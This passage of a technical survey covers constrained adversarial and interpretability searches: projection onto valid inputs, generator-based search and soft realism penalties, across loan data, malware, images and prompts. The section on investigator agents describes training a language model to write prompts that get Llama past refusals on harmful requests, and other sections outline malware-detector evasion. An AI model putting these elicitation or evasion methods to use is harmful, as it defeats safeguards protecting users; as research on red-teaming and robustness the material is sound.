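Images usually survive a small change to any pixel, but a table of records has rules that tie its fields together. In the loan data that Simonetto and colleagues used, the monthly installment $I$ depends on the amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $T$:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an installment of $332.14. If a search lowers the amount to $9,000 without changing the installment, the resulting record describes an impossible loan, because the correct installment would be $298.93.

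Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD on neural networks that screen loan applications and detect botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers). The altered records fooled the networks for 22.2% of the loan records and all of the botnet records, but none obeyed the rules for valid records. They then used a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, to look for a valid record near each altered one. On the botnet data, the solver repaired every record, but the network then classified all of them correctly. On the loan data, it found a valid record for only 2.43%, and none of those fooled the network.

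Simonetto and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search that started from copies of the real record, which already obeyed every rule, and optimized for validity, misclassification and closeness together. It found valid records that fooled the network for 97.48% of the loan applications and 100% of the botnet traffic, so those zeros do not prove that the networks are robust. The nearest valid record is not the one with the highest score, and a repair that ignores the score can destroy the effect that the search produced.

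Repairing inputs after the search can work if the search stays near the allowed set. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient steps that keep whole numbers whole and assign each categorical field exactly one category. It also changes few fields during the search, and a solver then repairs the result by changing as few additional fields as it can. On phishing-website data, 77.7% of the records both obeyed the rules and fooled the classifier before the solver ran, and 87.6% did afterwards. For ordinary PGD with tuned settings, the figures were 3.3% and 67.1%.

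The remaining difficulty is knowing the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues extract them automatically from data, as combinations of values that should not occur together. They test a set of rules in two ways: how many real records pass, and how many deliberately broken records fail. These are their results on a bank's marketing data:

| Number of rules | Real records that pass | Broken records that the rules catch |
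|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Even the best compromise, a set of 5,000 rules, rejects about one in nine real records and misses a quarter of the broken ones. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, warns that incomplete or badly specified rules can cause either error, letting invalid examples through or narrowing the search too much. It counts 13 studies that handle all three kinds of rule: which fields can change, which values each field may take, and how fields relate.

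Ben-Tov and colleagues then edited 11 real phishing websites by hand to try to match the altered records. Up to about 55% of the sites evaded the detector, but enforcing the extracted rules worked no better than just changing few fields. The rules included obvious facts, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven sites are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a record can satisfy every extracted rule and still describe a page that no one could build.

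### Programs that must run

The gap between a valid-looking record and a real object is much wider for software. A malware detector typically reduces a program to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A search may find a list that the detector classifies as harmless, but there may be no program with exactly those features. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must still do what it did before, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive ordinary cleaning, such as removing unused code.

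They compare meeting these conditions to projection. Adding one function call to a program also means adding valid parameters and any other code the call depends on, and the detector examines all of it. These unplanned additions, which they call side-effect features, shift the program away from the list the search selected. If the search had already found the best list under looser rules, the working program can at most equal that list's score, because the looser rules also allowed every list that a working program could produce.

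Projection after the fact is hard here, so the attack restricts its moves instead. It takes pieces of code from harmless Android apps and estimates in advance all the features each would add. The search adds these features to the malware's feature list, starting with those of the most helpful pieces, until the detector rates the list as harmless enough. The attack inserts the chosen pieces into the program only after this search, then checks that the result meets the conditions and still evades the detector. Excluding apps on which the code-editing tool crashed, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both tested detectors every time. They inserted the code in a way guaranteed to preserve the malware's behavior, and checked only that the altered apps installed and started.

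A success rate of this kind depends on the allowed moves, the search and the detector. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the search from that of the allowed moves by giving rival attacks the same collection of code pieces. Its search, which learns from experience which piece to insert next, succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors, a relative improvement of 21% to 39% over earlier attacks. Training detectors on the altered programs cut the success of two strong attacks to below 17%. The protection weakened when attackers had code pieces that the defender had not used in training, so a claim that a detector is robust applies only to a stated set of moves.

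The allowed set may also contain no solution. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues that searches over working programs can't guarantee even one successful variant, and that checking each candidate requires running it in an isolated environment. Rullo drops the requirement that results be working programs and instead generates vectors in a detector's internal representation. These vectors are useful for training a detector, which is the method's purpose, but they can't demonstrate an attack because they have no corresponding programs.

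### Real tokens only

For text, the most basic hard constraint is that the prompt must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, so the allowed choices at each position are about 50,000 isolated points in embedding space. Projection replaces each optimized embedding with the nearest of these points.

A line with two tokens shows why rounding loses the effect. Suppose token A is at 0, token B is at 1, and the search starts at A, with the score rising to the right. If the search moves to 0.4, rounding returns it to A and the whole gain disappears. If it moves to 0.6, rounding takes it to B, where the score is unknown because the search measured the slope between the tokens and never tried B. In general, rounding undoes any move shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token. Longer moves land on tokens the search has not tested, and in a twelve-token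 prompt this can happen at all twelve positions at once.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) avoids the problem because it never leaves the allowed set. To shortlist replacements, it estimates the effect of putting token $v$ at position $i$ of the prompt $t$:

$$f(t_{i \to v}) \approx f(t) + (e_v - e_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(t)$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of $v$. This is the same straight-line guess that misleads the rounding method. But GCG scores each candidate by running the model on it, so a bad estimate wastes a trial and can't end up in the result as a false success.

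The search takes many trials. Thompson and colleagues worked on eight prompts at a time, and one search took about 77,000 evaluations and about 200 seconds on a single graphics card. The search also gets stuck. In 60 runs on the same neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that some words consist of two tokens. Changing either token alone turns the word into nonsense, so a search that swaps one token at a time may never reach a better word that differs in both. Thompson and colleagues reduced the problem by restarting from a single surviving prompt every 30 rounds.

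A prompt made of valid tokens can still be nonsense, like the prompt that begins "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours". Adding rules by hand prevents only the faults that someone thought of. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model's next word "dog", the search often repeated "dog", so they banned any prompt containing those letters in sequence. The search then found prompts that began with "canine". Other methods use a language model to fill in parts of the prompt, which roughly projects it onto fluent text.

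### Choosing from a fixed dataset

The strictest limit allows only inputs from an existing dataset. Searching then means running the model on every input and keeping the ones that score highest. This requires no gradient, can't get stuck in a local optimum, and needs no definition of realism beyond the choice of dataset.

Thompson and colleagues used this method on the Pile. For the neuron that responds to "for example", they kept the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens. In another test, they chose 50 random directions in the model's activations at each of seven layers. For each direction, they compared the strongest activation in 100 million tokens of the Pile with the strongest one their optimizer found. Without a limit on fluency, the optimizer found stronger activations. When they kept only optimized prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the activations from the Pile were slightly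 stronger. So for these directions, most of the optimizer's advantage came from prompts unlike the Pile.

The choice between the methods can depend on how much compute they need. Scanning a dataset takes a long time, but one scan can serve thousands of features, whereas optimization has to start again for each one. Thompson and colleagues conclude that optimization takes much less compute for studying only a few features.

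Dataset examples can't show how a model responds to inputs missing from the dataset. The "example" neuron responds even more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone, and a search of the training data didn't find that combination. Even so, Fel and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which dataset examples helped people understand image networks more than feature visualizations did.

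A scan returns real examples, but they aren't representative. Sixty-four examples from 500 million tokens is about one for every eight million. They show what activates the neuron most strongly, which for this neuron is a misleading guide to weaker activations. Activations above 5 nearly always come from phrases about examples, while many other kinds of prompt produce activations up to 5.

### When the nearest point is ambiguous or expensive

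A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Boxes and balls are convex, and if a set is closed and convex, every input has a unique nearest point in it. Most sets of realistic inputs are not convex. For example, the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between two token embeddings is generally not the embedding of any token.

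*Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (Keegan and Ruthotto, 2026) uses two standard terms to describe where projection onto a curved surface fails. The medial axis is the set of points that have more than one nearest point on the surface. The reach is the smallest distance from the surface to the medial axis. For a sphere of radius 1, the medial axis is the center, which is equally far from every point on the surface, so the reach is 1. A flat surface has infinite reach. The projection is unique as long as each step stays within the reach. Sharper curves shorten the reach, so a heavily crumpled surface allows only short steps.

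Near the medial axis, a tiny difference in the step can move the projection to a distant part of the allowed set. The set may also consist of separate pieces, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' diagram for working programs. A search with short steps then stays in the piece where it started, even if another piece contains a better input.

The projection often has no formula, so every step must solve another optimization problem to find the nearest allowed point. Ben-Tov and colleagues identify their solver as a notable bottleneck. In one benchmark in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026), a projected gradient method took 48 to 79 milliseconds on average and ended at an allowed point only 76% to 81% of the time. The paper trains a neural network to approximate the projection in under a millisecond, including for sets in separate pieces. But an approximate projection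 can land outside the set, so it provides no hard guarantee unless each result is checked.

### Why solutions crowd the boundary

Close to the starting image, the score is approximately linear, $f(x_0 + \delta) \approx f(x_0) + g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. The best change inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is then $\varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$, which uses the full radius. The best change inside a box moves every pixel to its limit, so the result is a corner of the box. Unless the score peaks somewhere inside the allowed set, the search ends at the set's edge and returns an input about as far from the starting image as the constraint allows.

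Cutoffs on text work the same way. For the neuron in Thompson and colleagues' table of prompts, the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 has an activation of 2.59. The highest activation rises to 3.93 when the cutoff is raised to 403, their threshold for calling a prompt within distribution, and to 6.71 with no cutoff. The choice of cutoff therefore largely determines how strange the result will be, so reporting the prompt's perplexity is more informative than reporting that it passed the cutoff.

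Projection can also map different points outside the set to the same point in it. In the two-pixel example, any step that takes both pixels past 0.55 returns to the same corner of the box, however far it overshoots. In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) study this effect in neural networks whose outputs must respect limits such as budgets. If the network's raw output lies outside the allowed set, moving it straight outward doesn't change the projected output, so the gradient in that direction is zero and training can stall.

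Schneider and Kuhn's remedy is to shrink the whole space smoothly into the interior of the allowed set, along straight lines from a chosen point inside it. Different raw outputs then always lead to different allowed outputs, and ordinary gradient steps are enough. If the best allowed point lies on the boundary, the method can only approach it, because the raw output would have to grow without limit to reach it. The set must also be convex. They tested the method on decisions such as how to divide an investment portfolio, where people can write the allowed set as a list of inequalities, but nobody can do that for the set of realistic photographs.

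## Reparameterization: searching through a generator

Reparameterization doesn't need a description of the allowed set, only a way to produce inputs that belong to it. A function $G$, the generator, turns a vector of controls $z$ into an input $x = G(z)$, and the search adjusts the controls:

$$\max_z f(G(z)), \qquad \nabla_z f(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The matrix $J_G(z)$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each control. Multiplying the pixel gradient by the transpose of this matrix removes the part of the gradient that is at right angles to every small image change the controls can make. If the controls only shift and rotate a handwritten letter, a noise pattern that would fool the classifier hardly affects the search, because shifting and rotating can't produce it.

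The simplest generators only keep pixels within their legal range. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use one in an attack that sets each pixel through a control $\omega$:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh \omega + 1\big)$$

A control of 0 gives 0.5, which is mid-gray, and controls of −2 and 2 give 0.018 and 0.982. Every control gives a value between 0 and 1, so the search can take ordinary gradient steps without clipping. But the curve flattens near its ends, so a small change in the control changes a pixel at 0.982 about 14 times less than it changes a mid-gray pixel. No finite control gives pure black or white.

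Static satisfies this constraint as well as any photograph, so realism requires a generator that reflects the data. MACO, which fixes the Fourier magnitudes and adjusts the phases, reflects the data a little more closely, and generators that learn from data do so much more closely. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short vector called a latent code, and a decoder, which can serve as $G$, rebuilds the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. In a diffusion model, the controls are the starting noise and the text prompt. A simulator such as a 3D renderer needs no training, and its controls have known meanings, such as camera position. For text, the generator can be a language model that writes prompts.

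### Steering a diffusion model

In *DiG-IN* (2023), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein search for images through Stable Diffusion. To find images that one classifier recognizes and another doesn't, they use this procedure:

1. Draw random noise and encode a starting prompt, such as "a photograph of a koala", as a set of vectors. Make a separate copy of the vectors for each denoising step. Do the same for an empty prompt, which Stable Diffusion uses as a baseline to strengthen the effect of the text.
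2. Run 25 denoising steps to produce an image. The sampler adds no randomness of its own, so the same noise and vectors always give the same image.
3. Cut 16 random crops from the image, add a little noise to each, and compute the average score.
4. Work backwards through the crops and all the denoising steps to find how the score depends on the starting noise and on every copy of the vectors.
5. Adjust the noise and the vectors, then return to step 2. Stop after 15 rounds.

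The adjusted vectors need not match any prompt a person could write, so the search can reach images that would be hard to ask for in words.

The score can also be the activation of a neuron. Four neurons in one ImageNet classifier all responded to some kind of water. Ordinary Stable Diffusion images of water only weakly activated at least two of them. Images optimized for a neuron raised its activation to an average of between 12.7 and 18.2, depending on the neuron, and none of the four averaged more than 2.7 on images optimized for another. The activations could exceed those of every training image, so an image can look realistic and still push a neuron beyond its usual range.

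For another neuron, the search started from a photograph of a fiddler crab and included a penalty on changes to the crab. Maximizing the neuron's activation added sand, and minimizing it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" was 93% for the original photograph and 4% without the sand. An earlier pixel-based search had activated the neuron more strongly (9.76 versus 5.74), but its image consisted mostly of artificial patterns, and the classifier no longer recognized a crab. The search from the photograph was more informative despite the weaker activation, because it showed what the neuron contributes to a recognizable decision.

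Augustin and colleagues also compared CLIP with an ordinary classifier and found that CLIP labels a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a stone arch bridge "steel arch bridge". They looked for real photographs of the same things, and CLIP made both errors on many of them. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP mislabeled 14% of the viaducts as steel arch bridges. This is better evidence than the generated images, since the error occurs without the generator.

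Step 3 uses crops and noise because a diffusion model doesn't fully prevent adversarial patterns. Augustin and colleagues found that averaging over altered views led to more meaningful changes. In a study, 30 participants rated 76% of the method's counterfactual images as realistic, against 40% for an earlier method. Even a strong generator therefore produced some images that people didn't find realistic, and the study had already excluded images that failed to reach 80% confidence in the target class.

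### Patches from a GAN, checked with photographs

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched through BigGAN for patches that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Each patch covers one sixteenth of a photograph. The score averages over many photographs, positions and distortions, so the patch can't depend on one background. Penalties discourage fine-grained noise and, in some runs, patches that look artificial or resemble the target class.

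Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method, with 250 patches for each. The version that optimized pixels directly, without the generator or the appearance penalties, was the least effective at fooling the classifier. They also printed ten of their best patches and photographed each one beside nine everyday objects. The classifier's confidence in the target class averaged 31% but varied widely.

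These patches are far more effective than pictures of the target class. When Casper and colleagues used a shrunken photograph of the target class as the patch, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. So the visible content of an optimized patch may not be what fools the classifier. The search adjusts activations inside BigGAN as well as its input, so it can create patterns that BigGAN wouldn't normally produce.

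Casper and colleagues tested this with natural images. Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colored circles, which suggested a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the classifier's output changed from "bee" at 55% confidence to "fly" at 97%. BigGAN had made neither picture, so a hidden pattern from BigGAN could not have caused the change.

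The test shows that the classifier has this weakness, but not how often it matters. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images in this attack and reported averages for the six of 50 bee photographs on which the attack worked best. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. A bee photograph with a traffic light pasted over part of it is also unusual, even though both parts are real.

### Errors inside the data

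Generators let researchers test the common explanation that adversarial examples exist because they lie off the data. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known true generator, which draws a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. They attacked classifiers with ordinary projected gradient descent on the pixels, then searched for the nearest image the generator could produce to each adversarial image. The nearest image was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved away from the data at nearly a right angle.

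They explain this with a short argument. A well-trained classifier has an error score close to zero everywhere on the data surface. If a function is constant along a surface, its gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the data immediately. The argument assumes that the classifier is right about nearly all real inputs near the starting image.

Stutz and colleagues then searched along the surface. For datasets without a known generator, they trained a separate one for each class, combining an autoencoder with a GAN. The search encodes a real image as $z$ and looks for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that increases the classifier's error $L$ on the correct label $y$:

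$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(G(z+\zeta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\zeta_i| \le 0.3 \text{ for every } i$$

A generator for the digit 8 should always produce an 8, so if the classifier labels the image as anything else, the classifier is wrong. When Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes, some changes turned the image into another class, even when they cut the limit on the size of the changes to 0.1.

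Adversarial examples exist on the surface, but they were much harder to find. They involve recognizable changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Their frequency depends on how well the classifier has learned its task. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number of images grew, test error and the success rate of attacks along the surface both fell, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. In one type of network, pixel attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time whatever the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the surface are generalization errors, the kind a test set measures.

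In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) interpret similar errors differently. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera settings (ten numbers) and lighting settings (eleven numbers per light) from known ranges. Starting from a correctly classified image, an evolutionary search tries nearby settings and moves toward those where the classifier does worst. The search uses no gradients and stays within the ranges used for training.

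For a standard network, ResNet18, the search found a camera change that caused an error in 71% of cases. The average change was 1.83% of the camera's range. Lighting changes succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Madan and colleagues report accuracy and attack success separately, but together they show a clear pattern:

| Network | Accuracy on new images of the same objects | Camera attack succeeds | Lighting attack succeeds |
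|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT Distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The less accurate networks are generally easier to attack. ResNet18 already misclassifies a quarter of random views, so it isn't surprising that a search can often find a misclassified view near a correctly classified one. This agrees with the conclusion of Stutz and colleagues, although seven networks of different designs aren't enough to establish it.

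A simpler experiment is harder to explain this way. Madan and colleagues drew points from two separate boxes, with every coordinate between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks with over 99% accuracy still made errors near almost every correctly classified point, unless the training set was extremely large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed for robustness about a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million points weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the adversarial points to a training set of 100,000 didn't help.

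A classifier can have high accuracy and still make widespread errors because a test set samples points at random, while a search doesn't. The errors were near the edge of a class's range, where Madan and colleagues argue that training data almost never fall. In 500 dimensions, the average coordinate of a random point from the lower box is nearly always within 1 of zero, even though the box extends to 10. The adversarial points are therefore "in-distribution" only in the weaker sense that they lie in the distribution's support, and they are probably outside its typical set.

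The off-data explanation describes what unrestricted pixel searches usually return, but it can't account for all adversarial examples. The proof by Melamed and colleagues concerns directions in which the data never vary, so it doesn't apply to a small camera movement. Madan and colleagues favor the theory that high-dimensional data lie close to the true boundaries between classes. Their box experiment supports it, but they couldn't test it directly on images of objects, where the true boundary is hard to define. Their results on ImageNet photographs are weaker evidence, because a learned model produced the new camera angles and they removed its blurry outputs from the results.

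### A language model that writes the prompts

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to text with investigator agents. The generator is a language model, called the investigator, that receives a target response $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ meant to produce it. Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, as the target model. Once trained, an investigator can handle many target responses, whereas GCG starts a new search for each one.

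To begin training the investigator, Li and colleagues record the target model's responses to a large set of existing prompts, then fine-tune the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. The investigator learns to write prompts on the right topic, but these prompts often fail to produce the exact response.

The next stage uses direct preference optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. The investigator writes several prompts for a response, and each prompt is scored by how probable it makes that response under the target model. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the higher-scoring prompt of each pair. In some runs, the investigator ended up using a single trick, writing "repeat after me" followed by the response.

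To find other strategies, Li and colleagues train further investigators in rounds. In round $i$, the reward for a prompt is

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p^{(i-1)}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_m$ is the target model and $p^{(i-1)}$ is an average of the investigators from earlier rounds. The second term rewards prompts that those investigators would be unlikely to write. Once "repeat after me" has become common, it earns less, and the next investigator has to find something else. One later strategy was to open with a topic or summary from which the response follows naturally.

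Li and colleagues tested the method on 50 harmful requests that the model should refuse. The table gives the success rate when the investigator writes 25 prompts per request and submits the best one. Entropy measures how varied the investigator's prompts are.

| Investigator | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 42% | 0.33 |
| Round 1 (preference training) | 98% | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.29 |
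| Round 3 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | 86% | 0.55 |
| All rounds combined | 98% | 2.08 |

The later rounds add variety but don't raise the success rate. For comparison, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests in earlier work, but against an older model and with a different set of requests.

The method also works when the target is a description of a behavior. One model writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then writes a prompt for that response. For common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry, this elicited the false claim in 85% of cases, compared with 82% after fine-tuning alone. These rates depend on the judge, which was the same Llama model as the target model. In one example, the prompt was a dramatic first-person account of a vampire bite, and the model continued it with details of the transformation. Li and colleagues count this as a hallucination,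 but it could equally be fiction.

An investigator provides a weaker guarantee than a fixed image generator, because training changes the investigator. It starts from prompts in its training data, and training moves it toward whatever prompts earn reward. Li and colleagues limit this drift by penalizing prompts to which the target model assigns low probability. The prompts remain readable, but most people wouldn't write the instruction "exaclly output it in one line only", which appears in a prompt from round 3.

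The method covers single prompts, and *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) addresses the same problem for longer conversations. *AuditBench* (2026) uses the term "investigator agent" more broadly, for an existing model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that examines another model with a set of tools and has no special training in writing prompts.

### Controls outside the generator's training

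A learned generator produces realistic outputs only for latent codes $z$ similar to those used in training. The training codes often follow a standard normal distribution, and training does not determine what the generator does with a code far outside it. Without a limit on $z$, the search can therefore move away from this distribution, just as a search over pixels can move away from real images.

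Stutz and colleagues used codes of ten numbers and kept each number between −2 and 2. This box roughly matches the codes used in training. A random code has a length of about 3.2, and only about one in 60,000 is as long as the codes at the box's corners, which have a length of 6.3. The box also excludes 37% of random codes, because at least one of their numbers falls outside the range. They also limited each change to 0.3, which matters more because it keeps the search near the code of a real image.

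Penalizing the code's length is another option, but it pulls the search toward a code of all zeros, just as rewarding density pulls static toward flat gray. Requiring the typical length rules out only codes that are too short or too long.

*DiG-IN* mostly relies on small steps. With its settings for comparing classifiers, 15 rounds can change each number in the starting noise by only about 0.004, while those numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The text vectors can move about a hundred times as far, and no rule keeps them close to the encoding of a real sentence.

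Limiting the search to familiar codes doesn't guarantee realism either. Some random samples from the generators of Stutz and colleagues were visibly wrong, and most of their adversarial faces were not very realistic. Stable Diffusion often produces malformed hands and feet, and *DiG-IN* has the same problem because it uses Stable Diffusion. A generator can also add convincing details that don't affect the target model's output.

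### Inputs the generator can't produce

The search can't find a real input that no setting of the controls produces, however badly the target model handles that input. Madan and colleagues' renderer gives every object the same plain material and background, so a search using it can't find errors caused by texture or scenery, and finding no failures wouldn't rule them out.

With a learned generator, the gaps are harder to identify. *DiG-IN* reports a failed attempt to turn a photograph of one dog breed into a Clumber spaniel. Stable Diffusion didn't associate "Clumber" with a dog and generated an image of a person, which the search couldn't correct. This gap was visible because someone had asked for a particular breed. When the goal is to discover unknown failures, nothing shows that a concept is missing. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss weaknesses this way,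 though they found no such case in their evaluations.

The prompts used to fine-tune an investigator affect what its search can find. Li and colleagues compared an investigator fine-tuned on WildChat, which contains real users' messages and possibly some attacks written by people, with one fine-tuned on UltraChat, which is entirely synthetic. Both succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against the Llama model used in training. When Li and colleagues tried the same attack prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the WildChat investigator succeeded on 26% of the requests and the UltraChat investigator on none.

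One partial check is whether the generator can reproduce real inputs it didn't see in training. The standard method for recovering a photograph's starting noise often gives a poor copy, so Augustin and colleagues also adjust the empty-prompt vectors at every denoising step until the copy matches. A good match shows that some setting of the controls produces the photograph, but a 15-round search from random noise might never reach that setting.

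## Soft penalties and the choice of weight

With a soft penalty, the search may return any input, but unrealistic inputs lose some of their score. If $f(x)$ is the score and $u(x)$ measures how unrealistic the input is, the search maximizes

$$f(x) - \lambda\,u(x)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much score the search will trade for one more unit of realism in the input, but not how realistic the result will be.

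Suppose the score rises by $g$ for each unit the input moves away from a photograph, and the penalty is half the square of the distance $r$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The search maximizes $gr - \lambda r^2/2$, which peaks at $r = g/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, the search moves 2 units if the score rises by 4 per unit, and 4 units if it rises by 8. A hard constraint that kept the input within 2 units of the photograph would have stopped both searches at 2.

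Changing the units of the score has the same effect. If a neuron's activations were all ten times as large, $\lambda$ would have to be ten times as large to give the same input. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy and warn that other targets need different settings. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found in *ADAPT* that features in later layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B typically have much higher peak activations. Using the same weight for every layer therefore restrains the search less in later layers.

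Even on one task, the same weight can give very different results. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for prompts that help GPT-2 classify text, with a weight of 0.003 on fluency and 0.997 on the task. For movie reviews, the log perplexity of the ten-token prompts averaged 9.9, give or take 2.4, so runs with the same weight could easily differ tenfold in perplexity. The 0.003 also means little outside that study, because Shi and colleagues add up the surprise over the whole prompt, while Thompson and colleagues average it over the tokens. For a ten-token prompt, a weight of 0.003 on the total equals about 0.03 on the average.

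### What researchers penalize

For images, a simple penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \lvert x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}\rvert + \lvert x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}\rvert$$

Static, in which every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, has a high total variation because neighboring pixels differ by a third on average, so the penalty suppresses it. But a blank image has the lowest total variation, just as one repeated word has very low cross-entropy. The penalty therefore helps only while the score counteracts it, and if the penalty's weight is too large, the search returns a blank image.

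Counterfactual explanations instead penalize distance from the original input. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for automated decisions. Someone who has been refused a loan, for instance, would learn what would have had to be different for the answer to be yes. Given a record $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

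Here $\lambda$ multiplies the output error, not the distance $d$. In practice, the procedure is to solve for $x'$, increase $\lambda$ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target, so nobody has to choose the final weight. In the simplest case, the output is the input itself, the record starts at 0, the target is 1 and $d$ is the squared distance. The solution is then $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so weights of 1, 9 and 99 bring the output to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

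The choice of distance matters more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, which varies over a much smaller range than the exam score. It also set race to values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data code it only as 0 or 1. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 or 1, the grade averages changed more, and two came out as −1.6 and 8.4.

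Dividing each squared change by the variable's standard deviation kept the grade averages between 2.6 and 3.5, but the search still returned fractional race values. To rule these out with a hard constraint, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their example, that result changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race.

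As a default, they recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the variable's median absolute deviation:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{\lvert x_k - x'_k\rvert}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of variable $k$ from its median. For the five students in the example, it is 0.4 for the grade average and 10.2 for the exam, so changes of those sizes receive the same penalty. Using absolute changes also tends to leave most variables unchanged, and an explanation that changes only one or two is easier to understand. Under squared distance, the penalty is 16 for changing one variable by 4 but only 4 for changing four variables by 1 each, so the search favors small changes to several variables. Under absolute distance, both penalties are 4, and the search can concentrate on whichever variable has the most effect.

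For prompts, the usual penalty is cross-entropy. Cardoso and colleagues let the user set a threshold $H_0$ and penalize only the excess, so prompts below the threshold gain nothing from becoming more predictable. The weight can also change during the search. In round $k$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_k \max\big(0,\; H - H_0\big), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(k - k_{\text{mid}})}}$$

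where $H$ is the cross-entropy of the prompt. The weight starts low, reaches half its maximum in round $k_{\text{mid}}$ and then levels off. The number $s$ controls how sharply it rises. The early search can therefore pass through gibberish on its way to a readable prompt.

Red-teaming with reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the prompts, so the penalty applies to everything the writer tends to produce. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the writer's distribution $\pi$ has moved from that of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $r(x)$ as the reward for a prompt, training maximizes

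$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

and the exact solution is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\lambda}$$

Direct preference optimization, which Li and colleagues used to train their investigators, derives from this objective.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no prompt can become more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as common as under the reference model. For $\lambda = 0.1$, this limit is about 22,000 times. A prompt that the reference model writes once in a million tries could then come up as often as once in 45 tries, while twelve tokens of gibberish at 11 nats each would remain practically impossible. This is a clearer guarantee than most penalties give, but training only approximates the exact solution, and the result is only as realistic as the reference model's prompts.

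### Matching the statistics of real images

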